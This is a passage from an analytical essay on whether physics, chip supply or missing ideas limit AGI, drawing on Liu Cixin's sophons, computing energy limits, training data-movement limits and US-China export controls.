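An AGI might also discover the missing physics itself. Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a sufficiently good thinker could infer from a few observations. On an Earth where the average IQ is 140, stars begin to brighten and dim in a pattern that carries one bit of information a second. The first 4,194,304 bits form a picture, and more pictures follow at ten-year intervals. Physicists use them to work out the laws of another universe, which has five dimensions of space, and their descendants eventually escape into it.

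Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein used only a tiny fraction of the information in what he saw. He claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. If something like this is true, interfering with particle accelerators would be a weak defence against AGI, because AGI could learn what it needed from existing data.

Yudkowsky is probably right that humans waste evidence. In theory, one bit can on average rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so about 20 well-chosen bits could pick one hypothesis out of a million equally likely ones. A short video contains millions of bits. But to show how high the limit is, he imagines someone with infinite computing power who simulates every possible universe with simple laws. A real AGI would have a finite number of chips and would have to find the right hypothesis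 without trying them all.

Thinking of a theory is also much easier than knowing that it is true. Yudkowsky says only that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's theory. The two theories' predictions for an apple falling from a tree differ by less than one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. The physicists he imagines have the same problem, though they are brilliant and have plenty of time. After studying the first picture for ten years, they still have two incompatible theories. They need the second picture to choose between them, and after the third they have to make a major change to the one they chose.

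Yudkowsky mentions in passing the limit that matters most for the novel, which is that a bit carries no information about something it isn't correlated with. If the sophons make accelerator results truly random, even a perfect reasoner can learn nothing about particles from them. It would need other evidence, possibly from cosmic rays, which can strike the atmosphere with more energy than any accelerator has reached. Physicists found the pion by studying them. But the most energetic ones are rare, and nobody controls where they land. An AGI would get far more out of such evidence than people do, though *That Alien Message* gives no reason to expect it would be enough.

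### Physics for the weapon

Humanity may be able to build AGI with known physics and still lose to a rival civilisation because it lacks the physics needed to build a weapon. Carroll's argument covers the conditions in which brains and chips work, but a weapon may have to work outside those conditions.

The Trisolaran probe is an extreme example because the strong force holds its surface together. Ordinary solids are held together by electrical forces between atoms, and breaking one chemical bond takes a few electronvolts. Pulling one proton or neutron out of a typical nucleus takes about eight million. An AGI with complete knowledge of chemistry could design much better armour and explosives, but it would still be working with bond energies about a million times too low. Physicists have had a good theory of the strong force since 1973, but they know of no way to make a solid surface with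 it, and the known laws may not allow one. An AGI might be able to find out by calculation. If making such a surface depended on a law beyond the Core Theory, the AGI would need experiments to discover that law, and the sophons would interfere with them.

New physics has made new weapons possible before. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938, and the United States tested an atomic bomb less than seven years later. No improvement in conventional explosives would have produced one. Hahn and Strassmann's equipment fitted on a laboratory bench, so an enemy who had blocked only large accelerators would not have stopped their discovery.

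The United States and China work from the same published physics, and neither can spoil the other's experiments the way the sophons do. An undiscovered law of physics would hold both back about equally until one side found it. Most of the near-term military uses people expect from AGI, such as cyberattacks and better drones, need no new physics.

Humanity in the novel can also look for plans that don't depend on beating the probe in battle. Luo Ji's threat was one, and people could carry it out with physics they already had.

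## How close computers are to the limits set by physics

AGI may require no new physics, but the known laws of physics limit how much any machine can compute. If that limit were below what AGI requires, nobody could build it. Even a higher limit would matter in a race, because it would cap how many copies of an AGI its owner could run. The broadest limits apply to every possible computer, while much tighter ones apply to silicon chips and to the way developers now train AI.

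### The energy cost of erasing a bit

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing information must release heat. Suppose a memory cell holds either a 0 or a 1, and a computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell could have been in either of two states, and now it can be in only one, so its disorder has fallen. The second law of thermodynamics does not let total disorder fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much, in the form of heat. The minimum is:

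energy per erased bit = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10<sup>-23</sup> joules per kelvin), T is the temperature of the surroundings in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature (300 kelvin), the result is about 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules. A colder computer would use less energy for each bit, but refrigerating it would take at least as much energy as it saved.

Twenty watts (roughly what a brain runs on) is enough for about 7 × 10<sup>21</sup> bit erasures a second at Landauer's minimum. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) puts Nvidia's H100, then one of the best AI chips, at about 1.4 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations per joule on 16-bit numbers, so it could do 2.8 × 10<sup>13</sup> a second on 20 watts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one multiplication involves many erasures. The paper also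 estimates that a simple circuit for multiplying 16-bit numbers needs about 4,800 transistors. If each transistor erased one bit per operation at Landauer's minimum, 20 watts would be enough for about 1.5 × 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, or 50,000 times the H100's rate. Newer chips are more efficient, but not by nearly enough to close that gap.

Landauer's limit applies only to steps that destroy information. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both of its input bits are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs. A reversible gate keeps enough information to recover its inputs, so it has no minimum heat output. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that a computer could do any calculation reversibly. It would record its steps, copy out the answer, and then run backwards to clear the record without destroying information.

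Ordinary chips charge and discharge their transistors quickly and lose most of the stored energy as heat. Ho and colleagues accept that reversible circuits could in principle avoid this loss, but say that engineers would have to redesign the devices substantially. Reversible computing also needs extra memory and time.

### The ultimate laptop

Reversible computing does not escape a second limit, which concerns speed. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin showed in 1998 that quantum mechanics restricts how fast any system can move from one state to another that is fully distinguishable from it:

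maximum changes per second = 4E ÷ h

E is the system's average energy above the lowest it could have, and h is Planck's constant, 6.63 × 10<sup>-34</sup> joule-seconds. One joule allows about 6 × 10<sup>33</sup> changes a second. Dividing the energy among many processors doesn't raise the total, because each processor becomes slower in proportion. The machine has to contain this energy but doesn't have to use it up.

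In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied the formula to a computer with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre, which he called the ultimate laptop. He assumed that all of its mass was available as energy for computing. By Einstein's E = mc<sup>2</sup>, a kilogram contains 9 × 10<sup>16</sup> joules, enough for about 5.4 × 10<sup>50</sup> operations a second. Lloyd calculated that the laptop could store about 10<sup>31</sup> bits. Nobody knows how to build or control such a computer, which would have a temperature of hundreds of millions of degrees and would resemble a thermonuclear explosion.

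Each of Liu's sophons is a computer made from a single proton. A proton has a mass-energy of 1.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> joules, which by the same formula would allow 9 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations a second, as many as 900 million H100s. The speed limit therefore doesn't rule out a very fast computer of this kind, although there is no way to program it under known physics.

### How efficient silicon can get

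Ho and his co-authors estimate a ceiling for the kind of chip that companies actually make. They exclude reversible logic, light-based connections and several other alternatives, and assume calculations on 4-bit numbers, which need the least energy. The energy goes mainly on two things:

energy per operation = (energy per switch × switches) + (energy per wire × wires)

A transistor needs perhaps 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to hold a bit reliably, because otherwise random heat would keep flipping it. Allowing for other published estimates, they use a range of 3 × 10<sup>-20</sup> to 10<sup>-18</sup> joules for each switch. They assume that one operation involves between 30 and 3,000 switches, and at least as many wires. Charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its length and to the square of the voltage. Engineers can shorten the wires and lower the voltage, but if the voltage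 drops too far, the circuits make errors or leak current. (The paper gives Landauer's minimum as 4 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules, which leaves out the ln 2, but its ranges are too wide for this to matter.)

They draw random values from these ranges many times and get a central estimate of 4.7 × 10<sup>15</sup> 4-bit operations per joule, with a typical error of a factor of five either way. A 16-bit multiplication should take about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one, so the limit for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10<sup>14</sup> per joule, about 200 times the H100's efficiency. At that limit, 20 watts, roughly the power a brain uses, would run almost 6 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Carlsmith thinks 10<sup>15</sup> a second is probably enough to match a brain, so ordinary silicon might eventually do the same work on less power.

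In the 15 years before the paper, the energy efficiency of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, doubled about every 2.7 years. A 200-fold improvement takes between seven and eight doublings, so at that pace chips would reach the ceiling in the mid-2040s. The factor-of-five error moves that date by about six years in either direction.

This limit applies to computation per joule, so anyone can compute more by using more energy. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it at full power for five years cost only about $3,000. But if chips became very cheap, the price of energy would set a minimum price for compute.

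### Moving data in a large training run

Connecting many chips creates a different limit. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, examine how large a training run can get if it must finish in three months. An H100 can do about 300 multiply-and-add steps in the time it takes to fetch one byte from its main memory, so it stays busy only if it uses each number it fetches many times. As developers spread the same work over more chips, each chip gets a smaller piece, reuses its numbers less and exchanges more data with the others.

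With H100s and the usual connections between them, they find that each chip drops below 80% of the useful work it could sustain alone at about 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. The threshold is about 7 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP for sparse models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text. Developers can still go further by adding chips, but they get less work from each one.

At about 2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP, adding chips stops helping. A model processes text in batches and adjusts its parameters, the numbers it learns, after each one. It can't start the next batch until it has finished the adjustment, and within a batch each layer must wait for the layer before it. Every step takes at least a few microseconds, however many chips share the work. The calculation for a model with 100 blocks of layers goes like this:

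- Each batch involves at least 400 steps in sequence, because every block does two multiplications on the way forward and two on the way back. At 9 microseconds a step, a batch takes 3.6 milliseconds.
- Three months is about 7.8 million seconds, enough for 2.2 billion batches.
- At 4 million tokens (words or pieces of words) per batch, the model sees about 8.6 × 10<sup>15</sup> tokens.
- A common rule of thumb is to train on 20 tokens per parameter, so the largest model worth training has about 4.3 × 10<sup>14</sup> parameters.
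- Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, or about 2.2 × 10<sup>31</sup> FLOP in all.

Several of these assumptions could change. Cutting every delay tenfold would alone raise the first threshold from 2 × 10<sup>28</sup> to 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP. Giving all the chips the fast connections that now link only small groups would alone raise it to 4 × 10<sup>29</sup>, and doing both would raise it to 5 × 10<sup>31</sup>. Larger batches might help even more by letting chips do more work at once, but beyond some size, extra examples add very little to what the model learns. If the useful batch size grows as quickly as one group of researchers has reported, the threshold could rise to 3 × 10<sup>33</sup>, though Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that rather optimistic.

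A patient civilisation could also train for longer. A ten-year run is 40 times as long as a three-month one, which allows 40 times as many tokens and 40 times as many parameters. The absolute limit would therefore rise 1,600-fold, to about 3.6 × 10<sup>34</sup> FLOP. Humanity in the novel could wait that long, unlike a company whose rivals release a new model every few months.

In late 2024 the largest known training run used about 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and the largest runs were growing 4.2-fold a year. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph therefore expected training runs to reach the first threshold in about three years and the absolute limit in about seven. Two more years of growth at that rate would put the largest run at roughly 1.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, about an eleventh of the first threshold. This figure is only an extrapolation, because the leading laboratories have become secretive about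 their methods.

Lack of money may stop the growth first. At September 2024 rental prices, a run of 10<sup>30</sup> FLOP would have cost more than a trillion dollars.

### Dettmers and Fu

Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, has made his name by getting AI models to run on less memory. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay of December 2025, Dettmers argues that physical limits rule out AGI. His argument goes roughly as follows:

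1. Moving data limits useful computing more than arithmetic does.
2. Steady progress in any field takes exponentially growing resources.
3. Better GPUs used to supply much of that growth, but GPUs have almost stopped improving.
4. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, is already close to the physical optimum.
5. AI can therefore scale up for only one or two more years, and AGI won't happen.

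Dan Fu replied a week later. He teaches at the University of California, San Diego, and leads work on GPU software at the company Together AI, whose *Research POV* (2025) summarises his case.

Fu accepts that the constraints on moving data are real, but he thinks developers waste much of the hardware they have. He says leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-4, often use only about 20% of their chips' peak arithmetic, and running a finished model often uses less than 10%. Dettmers could answer that these figures support his argument, since he writes that engineers could easily put far more arithmetic on a chip but memory could not keep it supplied. It is an engineering question how much of the idle 80% better software could recover. Even perfect software would make training only five times more efficient, which equals a little over a year of growth at the rate training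 runs are growing, 4.2-fold a year.

The claim about exponential resources is roughly right for AI, since developers have to multiply compute each time they want a similar reduction in a model's error rate. But usefulness can rise faster than accuracy. Suppose a model gets each step of a task right 99% of the time and can't correct its mistakes. It has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, or a 138-step task if its accuracy rises to 99.5%. Halving the error rate doubles the length of task the model can finish with the same chance of success, and the longer task may be worth much more than twice as much.

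Dettmers says that GPU performance per dollar peaked around 2018, and that later gains came from improvements that manufacturers can make only once. For example, they added circuits for multiplying matrices and moved from 16-bit numbers to 8-bit and then 4-bit ones. He is right that there is little room left to reduce the number of bits, since a number can't have fewer than one. Fu replies that models have yet to benefit fully from the reductions already made, because developers still have to learn to train them with 4-bit numbers.

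Ho and his co-authors estimate that physics permits a 200-fold gain in energy efficiency. This does not refute Dettmers, who is talking about what manufacturers can deliver at a reasonable price. But it does imply that if GPUs stop improving now, the laws of physics are not the only reason.

He offers no calculation to show that the transformer is close to optimal, but he argues that alternatives can't gain much because they address the same problem. He and Fu debated their essays on the MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), which ended with a discussion of designs beyond the classic transformer, including some that developers already use in real systems.

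The main weakness of the argument is that Dettmers never says how much computation AGI needs. To show that AGI won't happen, he would have to show that it needs more than people can reach. If Carlsmith is right about the brain, speed alone is not the obstacle to running one AGI. Training it could take vastly more computation than running it, but nobody knows how much more.

Dettmers also argues that biology has reached its own physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not supply enough energy for a baby with a larger brain. Even if that is true, the limit comes from pregnancy and doesn't apply to computers, since a data centre can use millions of times as much power as a brain.

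Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Dettmers thinks true AGI must also do physical work, and he expects robots to have little effect because collecting their training data costs so much. His definition is broader than the one used here, so his doubts about robots are more about what AGI could build than about whether anyone can create it.

He also argues that an AI could not improve itself without limit, because it too would face diminishing returns. MacAskill and Moorhouse's model already allows for diminishing returns, but it relies on very fast growth in AI research effort. If GPUs stopped improving, that growth would have to come from more chips and better algorithms.

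Fu and Dettmers disagree less about current AI than the titles of their articles suggest. Fu reports that AI agents can help experts with the difficult work of writing the low-level programs that run GPUs. In January 2026 Dettmers wrote that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text, although he had spent over 100 hours trying to automate his email and found Gmail faster.

### The evidence from 2026

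Fu predicted that hardware already on its way would produce better models. He pointed out that the models of 2025 had been trained on older chips, and that clusters of more than 100,000 of the newest GPUs had yet to make a difference. Nine months later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote that OpenAI's new model Astra had achieved AGI after training on 100,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*).

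Huang sells those chips, so his opinion that Astra is AGI is weak evidence. The number of chips is more useful because it suggests that OpenAI trained on the kind of cluster Fu was expecting, though it doesn't show how much of Astra's ability came from the chips and how much from better methods. Dettmers expected scaling to keep working until about the end of 2027, so one model in 2026 can't prove him wrong.

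The number of chips also gives a rough estimate of how close training runs are to the data-movement limit. If each chip can do 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and OpenAI trained for three months at the 20% utilisation that Fu describes, the run would have used about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. That is a fiftieth of the level at which H100 clusters start to lose efficiency. The run's length and efficiency are guesses, so the real figure could easily be several times higher or lower, but it would probably still be below that level.

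### Which limits bind

Landauer's minimum and the silicon ceiling have no direct effect on today's output. Data movement, however, already leaves expensive chips idle, and within a few years it could start to make larger runs noticeably less efficient. Each further gain would then cost developers more, long before they reached a size they could not exceed.

Humanity in the novel has enough time to reach limits that no company faces now. If computers kept improving at the past rate, its engineers would reach the limits of ordinary silicon within about 25 years, with most of the four centuries still to go. They could then build more machines or develop reversible ones, and neither would require the physics that the sophons are blocking. The Trisolarans can already compute with a proton, so silicon's limits would not constrain them.

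The United States and China face the same physical limits, but the country with the larger training runs would reach them first. If those limits slowed its progress, the other country could catch up without discovering anything new.

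## Whether the supply of compute is the bottleneck

Physics allows far more computing than anyone has built. So if a shortage of compute is holding AGI back, as Mowshowitz thought it might be, it is a shortage of something people already know how to make. The United States has spent four years trying to impose such a shortage on China, and the results are some of the best evidence of how much compute matters.

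### What developers do with compute

Larger training runs have produced steadily more capable models, and much of the training no longer uses text from the internet. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks such as hard mathematics problems, and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. American companies use more than half their compute for this and related techniques, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

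The final run that produces a model is a small part of the cost of developing it. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, reports that most of a developer's compute goes to experiments. Researchers often can't tell whether a new method will still work at a larger scale without trying it. Poorer companies, such as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z.ai), also spend much more on experiments than on their final runs.

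Developers also need compute to serve customers, whose payments fund the next round of chips. Epoch AI expects developers to gain a good deal within a few years from using AI to speed up their own research. It thinks this could widen the gap between rich and poor developers even if the ratio of their compute stayed the same.

A company that is short of chips can still train one good model if it gives up experiments or customers to do it. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares such a company to a firm with only a few production lines, which can build a flagship product but can't make many or make them cheaply. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose V4 model is both capable and cheap, seems to be in this position. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* argues that V4's low price hardly matters while DeepSeek lacks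 the compute to offer it to many people.

### From lithography to electricity

Chip makers begin with lithography, which uses light to print circuit patterns on a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths print finer patterns. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that use extreme ultraviolet light, and the American and Dutch governments have blocked their sale to China since 2019, according to 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that publishes career advice and a podcast about AI.

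The next step is to run a factory around the machines. SMIC, the foundry that makes Huawei's AI processors, has older equipment and so has to print its finest layers in several passes, which takes longer and gives more chances for error. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* says the controls on equipment have kept SMIC at the 7-nanometre generation of chips, which TSMC, Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer, was already mass-producing in 2018.

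A fast processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of memory chips stacked and wired together vertically. The Chinese company CXMT has started making a generation of it called HBM3, which South Korean firms began shipping in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, the Hindustan Times reports. If one bad layer ruined an eight-layer stack, a yield of 20% would mean that each layer came out right about 82% of the time. Raising that to 95% would bring the yield to 66%, more than tripling usable output from the same factory.

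Memory may currently be China's tightest constraint. American rules have banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China since December 2024, and 80,000 Hours reports that Huawei could use Chinese memory in only about 16% of this year's AI chips. The rest depend on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* says that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028 without foreign memory.

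Manufacturers then package the processor and memory together, close enough to exchange data quickly. In 2023 TSMC had too little packaging capacity to meet the demand for Nvidia's chips, even though it could make the processors. Finally, the chips need a data centre and the electricity to run it. With cooling and other equipment, a million H100s need roughly 1.4 gigawatts, about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, so power is more likely to limit American developers than Chinese ones.

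None of these steps requires a discovery in fundamental physics. The difficulty is in the engineering, as China's attempt to build its own lithography machines shows. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took nearly two decades to get from its first prototype to machines that made commercial chips.

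Humanity in the novel could wait decades for such machines, but China may not be able to, because the United States might build AGI before Chinese factories catch up.

### Export controls as an experiment

The American controls on advanced AI chips, which began in October 2022, come close to a natural experiment, in which an outside event takes something away from one group and leaves a similar group alone. The controls cut Chinese developers' access to hardware for reasons that had little to do with how good their researchers were. If compute is the bottleneck, Chinese AI should fall behind by an amount that depends on the size of the shortage.

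The controls have never been complete. Some chips reached China legally, others were smuggled in, and Chinese companies rented many more abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that an October 2023 rule banned exporting chips to other countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but didn't expressly mention renting out the chips' computing power. Data centres for Chinese customers soon went up across Southeast Asia. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2025 four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with training data on 60 hard drives in their suitcases, because sending it over the internet could have taken months.

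The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that chips rented abroad provide nearly a quarter of China's compute and smuggled chips another fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, on the Russian site ServerNews, gives the institute's underlying estimate that China has compute equal to 4.6 million H100s, of which it rents about 1 million.

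Smuggling is the hardest part to count. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled through 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's compute at the time. The Institute's smaller share could be right for 2026 if other sources have grown faster than smuggling, but Epoch's range is so wide that almost any explanation would fit it.

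The Institute also estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much AI compute as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad (reported in *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy). Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, the Institute calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The observed lead is about 6.5 months, and the Institute attributes the difference to distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

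### Checking the 13 months

The calculation depends on how fast effective compute grows, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If Chinese developers use the same methods as American ones but have a sixteenth of the compute, they are where the Americans were when American effective compute was a sixteenth of today's. So:

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

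If a 16-fold ratio corresponds to a lag of 13 months, effective compute grows about 13-fold a year. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that the largest training runs were growing 4.2-fold a year, which leaves a factor of about 3.1 a year for algorithmic progress. That is close to a common estimate of threefold, so the Institute's 13-month lag fits the usual assumptions.

Those assumptions are open to dispute. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year*, argues for a far higher rate, at least for matching what the best models can already do. One reader suggested 16 to 26 times, while another thought 60 was too high and 3 too low. The rate makes a large difference to what a 16-fold advantage is worth:

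| Algorithmic progress per year | Growth in effective compute per year | Lead from 16 times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.2-fold | 23 months |
| 3-fold | 12.6-fold | 13 months |
| 16-fold | 67-fold | 8 months |
| 60-fold | 252-fold | 6 months |

Faster algorithmic progress shortens the lead because the formula assumes that both sides get new methods at the same time. At 60-fold progress, the difference in compute would explain the whole observed lag without distillation, which is training on stronger models' outputs. But a high rate of catching up probably already includes some of what followers gain from distillation, so using it here could count those gains as ordinary progress.

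The compute ratio is uncertain too. *Why America Wins*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, puts US compute at only five times China's and forecasts that China will lag by three to six months. With threefold algorithmic progress, a fivefold ratio gives a lead of seven to eight months, close to the observed lag. The argument that distillation has closed half of a 13-month gap therefore depends on the Institute's higher ratio.

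If the Institute is right, the 6.5 months that distillation recovers are equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute, since four is the square root of 16. Epoch AI reaches a similar figure from experiments in which developers trained smaller models on the outputs of larger ones. It guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but by less than tenfold. It calls this evidence patchy, and the savings varied widely between tests.

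### Doing much with little

DeepSeek is the usual counterexample to the claim that compute is the bottleneck. In January 2025 it released R1, which rivalled the best American models, and people widely repeated its claim to have spent about $6 million on training. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Epoch AI thinks many claims about how cheap R1 was are exaggerated, but still estimates that DeepSeek used only 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. Its very rough guess for OpenAI's o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, is 4 × 10<sup>25</sup>.

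OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only four months earlier. At threefold a year, algorithmic progress would have cut the compute needed by about a third in that time, far less than 90%. If the guess about o1 is right, DeepSeek's researchers made a real difference. But they also knew by then that the approach worked. Epoch AI points out that several other developers followed o1 within months, some of them also with much less compute, and that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, produced most of the major advances. DeepSeek's success shows that a follower can manage with much less compute, but it is weaker evidence that a leader could.

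Chinese developers complain of a shortage of compute. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, and that money had never been a problem. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that American developers might have ten to a hundred times as much compute. He said OpenAI and others could put much of it into next-generation research, while his own side needed most of its compute to deliver existing products. He gave a Chinese company at most a 20% chance of overtaking the American leaders within three to five years.

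Lin's description fits RAND's account of the effects of a shortage, because Qwen could keep releasing good models while having too little compute left for experiments. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a former ByteDance researcher who said that a lack of chips and good data had also pushed some Chinese companies into distilling Anthropic's Claude instead of building their own infrastructure. If so, some of the distillation that looks like a way around the compute shortage is also a result of it.

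Public statements are an unreliable measure of the gap, though. Epoch AI quotes Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu, saying that the gap might be widening, but in June he was more confident. After Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the best American model on the market, in early 2027, Tang replied that it "won't take that long", according to the Hindustan Times.

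### Money, talent and Beijing's choices

Chinese developers have less money than American ones, as well as less access to chips. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. In testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan blamed both export controls and limited capital for Chinese developers' lack of compute.

Figures from the AI Futures Project allow a rough comparison of the effects of sanctions and lower spending. It estimates that sanctions make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies, and cites reports that they spent about a quarter as much on AI chips as American companies in 2025. Together, these would give American companies about 6.4 times as much new compute, mostly because they spent more. But the two causes are hard to separate, since a company that can't buy the best chips has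 less reason to raise money for them, and one that can't serve many customers earns less.

This weakens the export controls as an experiment more than it weakens the case for compute. A developer that can't afford chips is as short of them as one that can't import them. But money also buys researchers and data, so a poor company might fall behind for lack of them even with plenty of chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. More than half of the world's top AI researchers did their first degrees in China, but many of them work in America.

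Beijing has also turned down some compute. In January 2026 the United States approved sales to China of the H200, an Nvidia chip more powerful than anything Huawei makes. China told its companies to hold off on buying it, to protect its own chip industry. The Institute for Progress found that Huawei had no plans for an equally good chip before the last quarter of 2027. If Beijing believed compute alone would decide the race within a year or two, it would probably have let its companies buy the H200s, so it either expects a longer race or thinks something else matters more.

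### The rules of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule intended to close the rental gap. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere abroad if they know it will give Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. Companies that already provide more than this have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), so existing arrangements can continue into February 2027. The rule also tightens checks on foundries that make chips for Chinese designers.

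ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented chips make up a fifth of China's compute but a third of what it can use for frontier training, because rented clusters are larger. That third is about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, roughly as much as Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. The six months in the title are the delay before Chinese companies reach a given amount of compute, which is different from a delay in what their models can do. In ChinaTalk's model, blocking each additional tenth of the rented compute adds a little over a month of delay by the end of 2028, so a six-month delay would require blocking roughly half of it.

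Even that much may be hard to stop. Compute used only for commercial recommendation systems needs no licence, and one company, probably ByteDance, provides 69% of the revenue of the operator of Malaysia's two largest sites. ChinaTalk also doubts that the Commerce Department will enforce the rule firmly. A consultant told the Hindustan Times that intermediaries might move the business to data centres in Japan or Kazakhstan.

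Chinese companies are already reporting delays and shortages. Tencent's president told analysts that training of its Hunyuan models would slow down and updates would be late. Oracle had cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent earlier in November, before the rule came out, after American officials expressed concern. Alibaba's chief executive said the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, and it will increasingly train Qwen on chips from its own subsidiary. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) cites Reuters on delayed releases at Zhipu and reports an estimate that China's lag could grow to nine months.

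That estimate is close to what the compute view predicts. If the rule removed a third of the compute Chinese developers can use for frontier training, the American advantage would rise from 16-fold to 24-fold. With effective compute growing 13-fold a year, the lag would grow by about two months, from 6.5 to 8.5. It would grow further if American developers expanded faster than Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress had expected China's total compute to nearly double in 2027, with a third of it rented by the end of the year, but it made that forecast before the new rule.

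American developers are also trying to stop distillation. ChinaTalk reports Anthropic's claim that early measures have cut the data harvested from its models by 90–99%, though Anthropic expects people to find ways around them. If distillation stopped working and the rented compute also disappeared, the lag would be about 15 months by the same arithmetic. Both restrictions are tightening at once, so a larger lag in 2027 won't by itself show which of them caused it.

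Comparing Chinese companies with each other might be more informative. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and they are first in line for the best Chinese ones. DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu have smaller reserves, if any, so the compute view predicts that they will fall behind the larger companies first. They also have less money, and the Hindustan Times notes that most of them must keep releasing new models to raise more, so a chip shortage that slowed their releases could quickly leave them short of funds too. Stockpiles and the 90-day period will probably hide much of the effect until the middle of the year. If the lag is still only six months at the end of 2027, that would be strong evidence against the compute view, provided the rented clusters have really closed and distillation has become difficult.

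## Whether missing ideas are the bottleneck

The Trisolarans can turn a proton into a computer, so they have plenty of compute. If Mowshowitz is right to infer that they have failed to build AGI, they probably lack a necessary idea. A missing idea could also prevent AGI on Earth, however many chips either country buys.

"Research insight" can mean steady efficiency gains, which let developers get the same result with less compute each year. A developer who falls behind on these can still make up for it by buying more chips. It can also mean finding a missing principle, without which no amount of compute would produce AGI. That principle would be an unmet requirement of the kind described at the start, like undiscovered physics, except that no sophon is blocking the search for it.

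### Measuring steady progress

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. The direct way to measure it is to compare the least compute anyone has used to reach the same level at different dates. If developers needed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in 2023 and 10<sup>23</sup> two years later, the requirement fell tenfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) warns that few models have both a known training cost and comparable test scores, so a few data points can determine the result. Some of these calculations produce absurd rates, such as 30,000-fold a year.

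*Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the origin of the common threefold estimate, fits a statistical model instead. It begins with a formula for how badly a language model predicts text:

error = E + A ÷ N<sup>α</sup> + B ÷ D<sup>β</sup>

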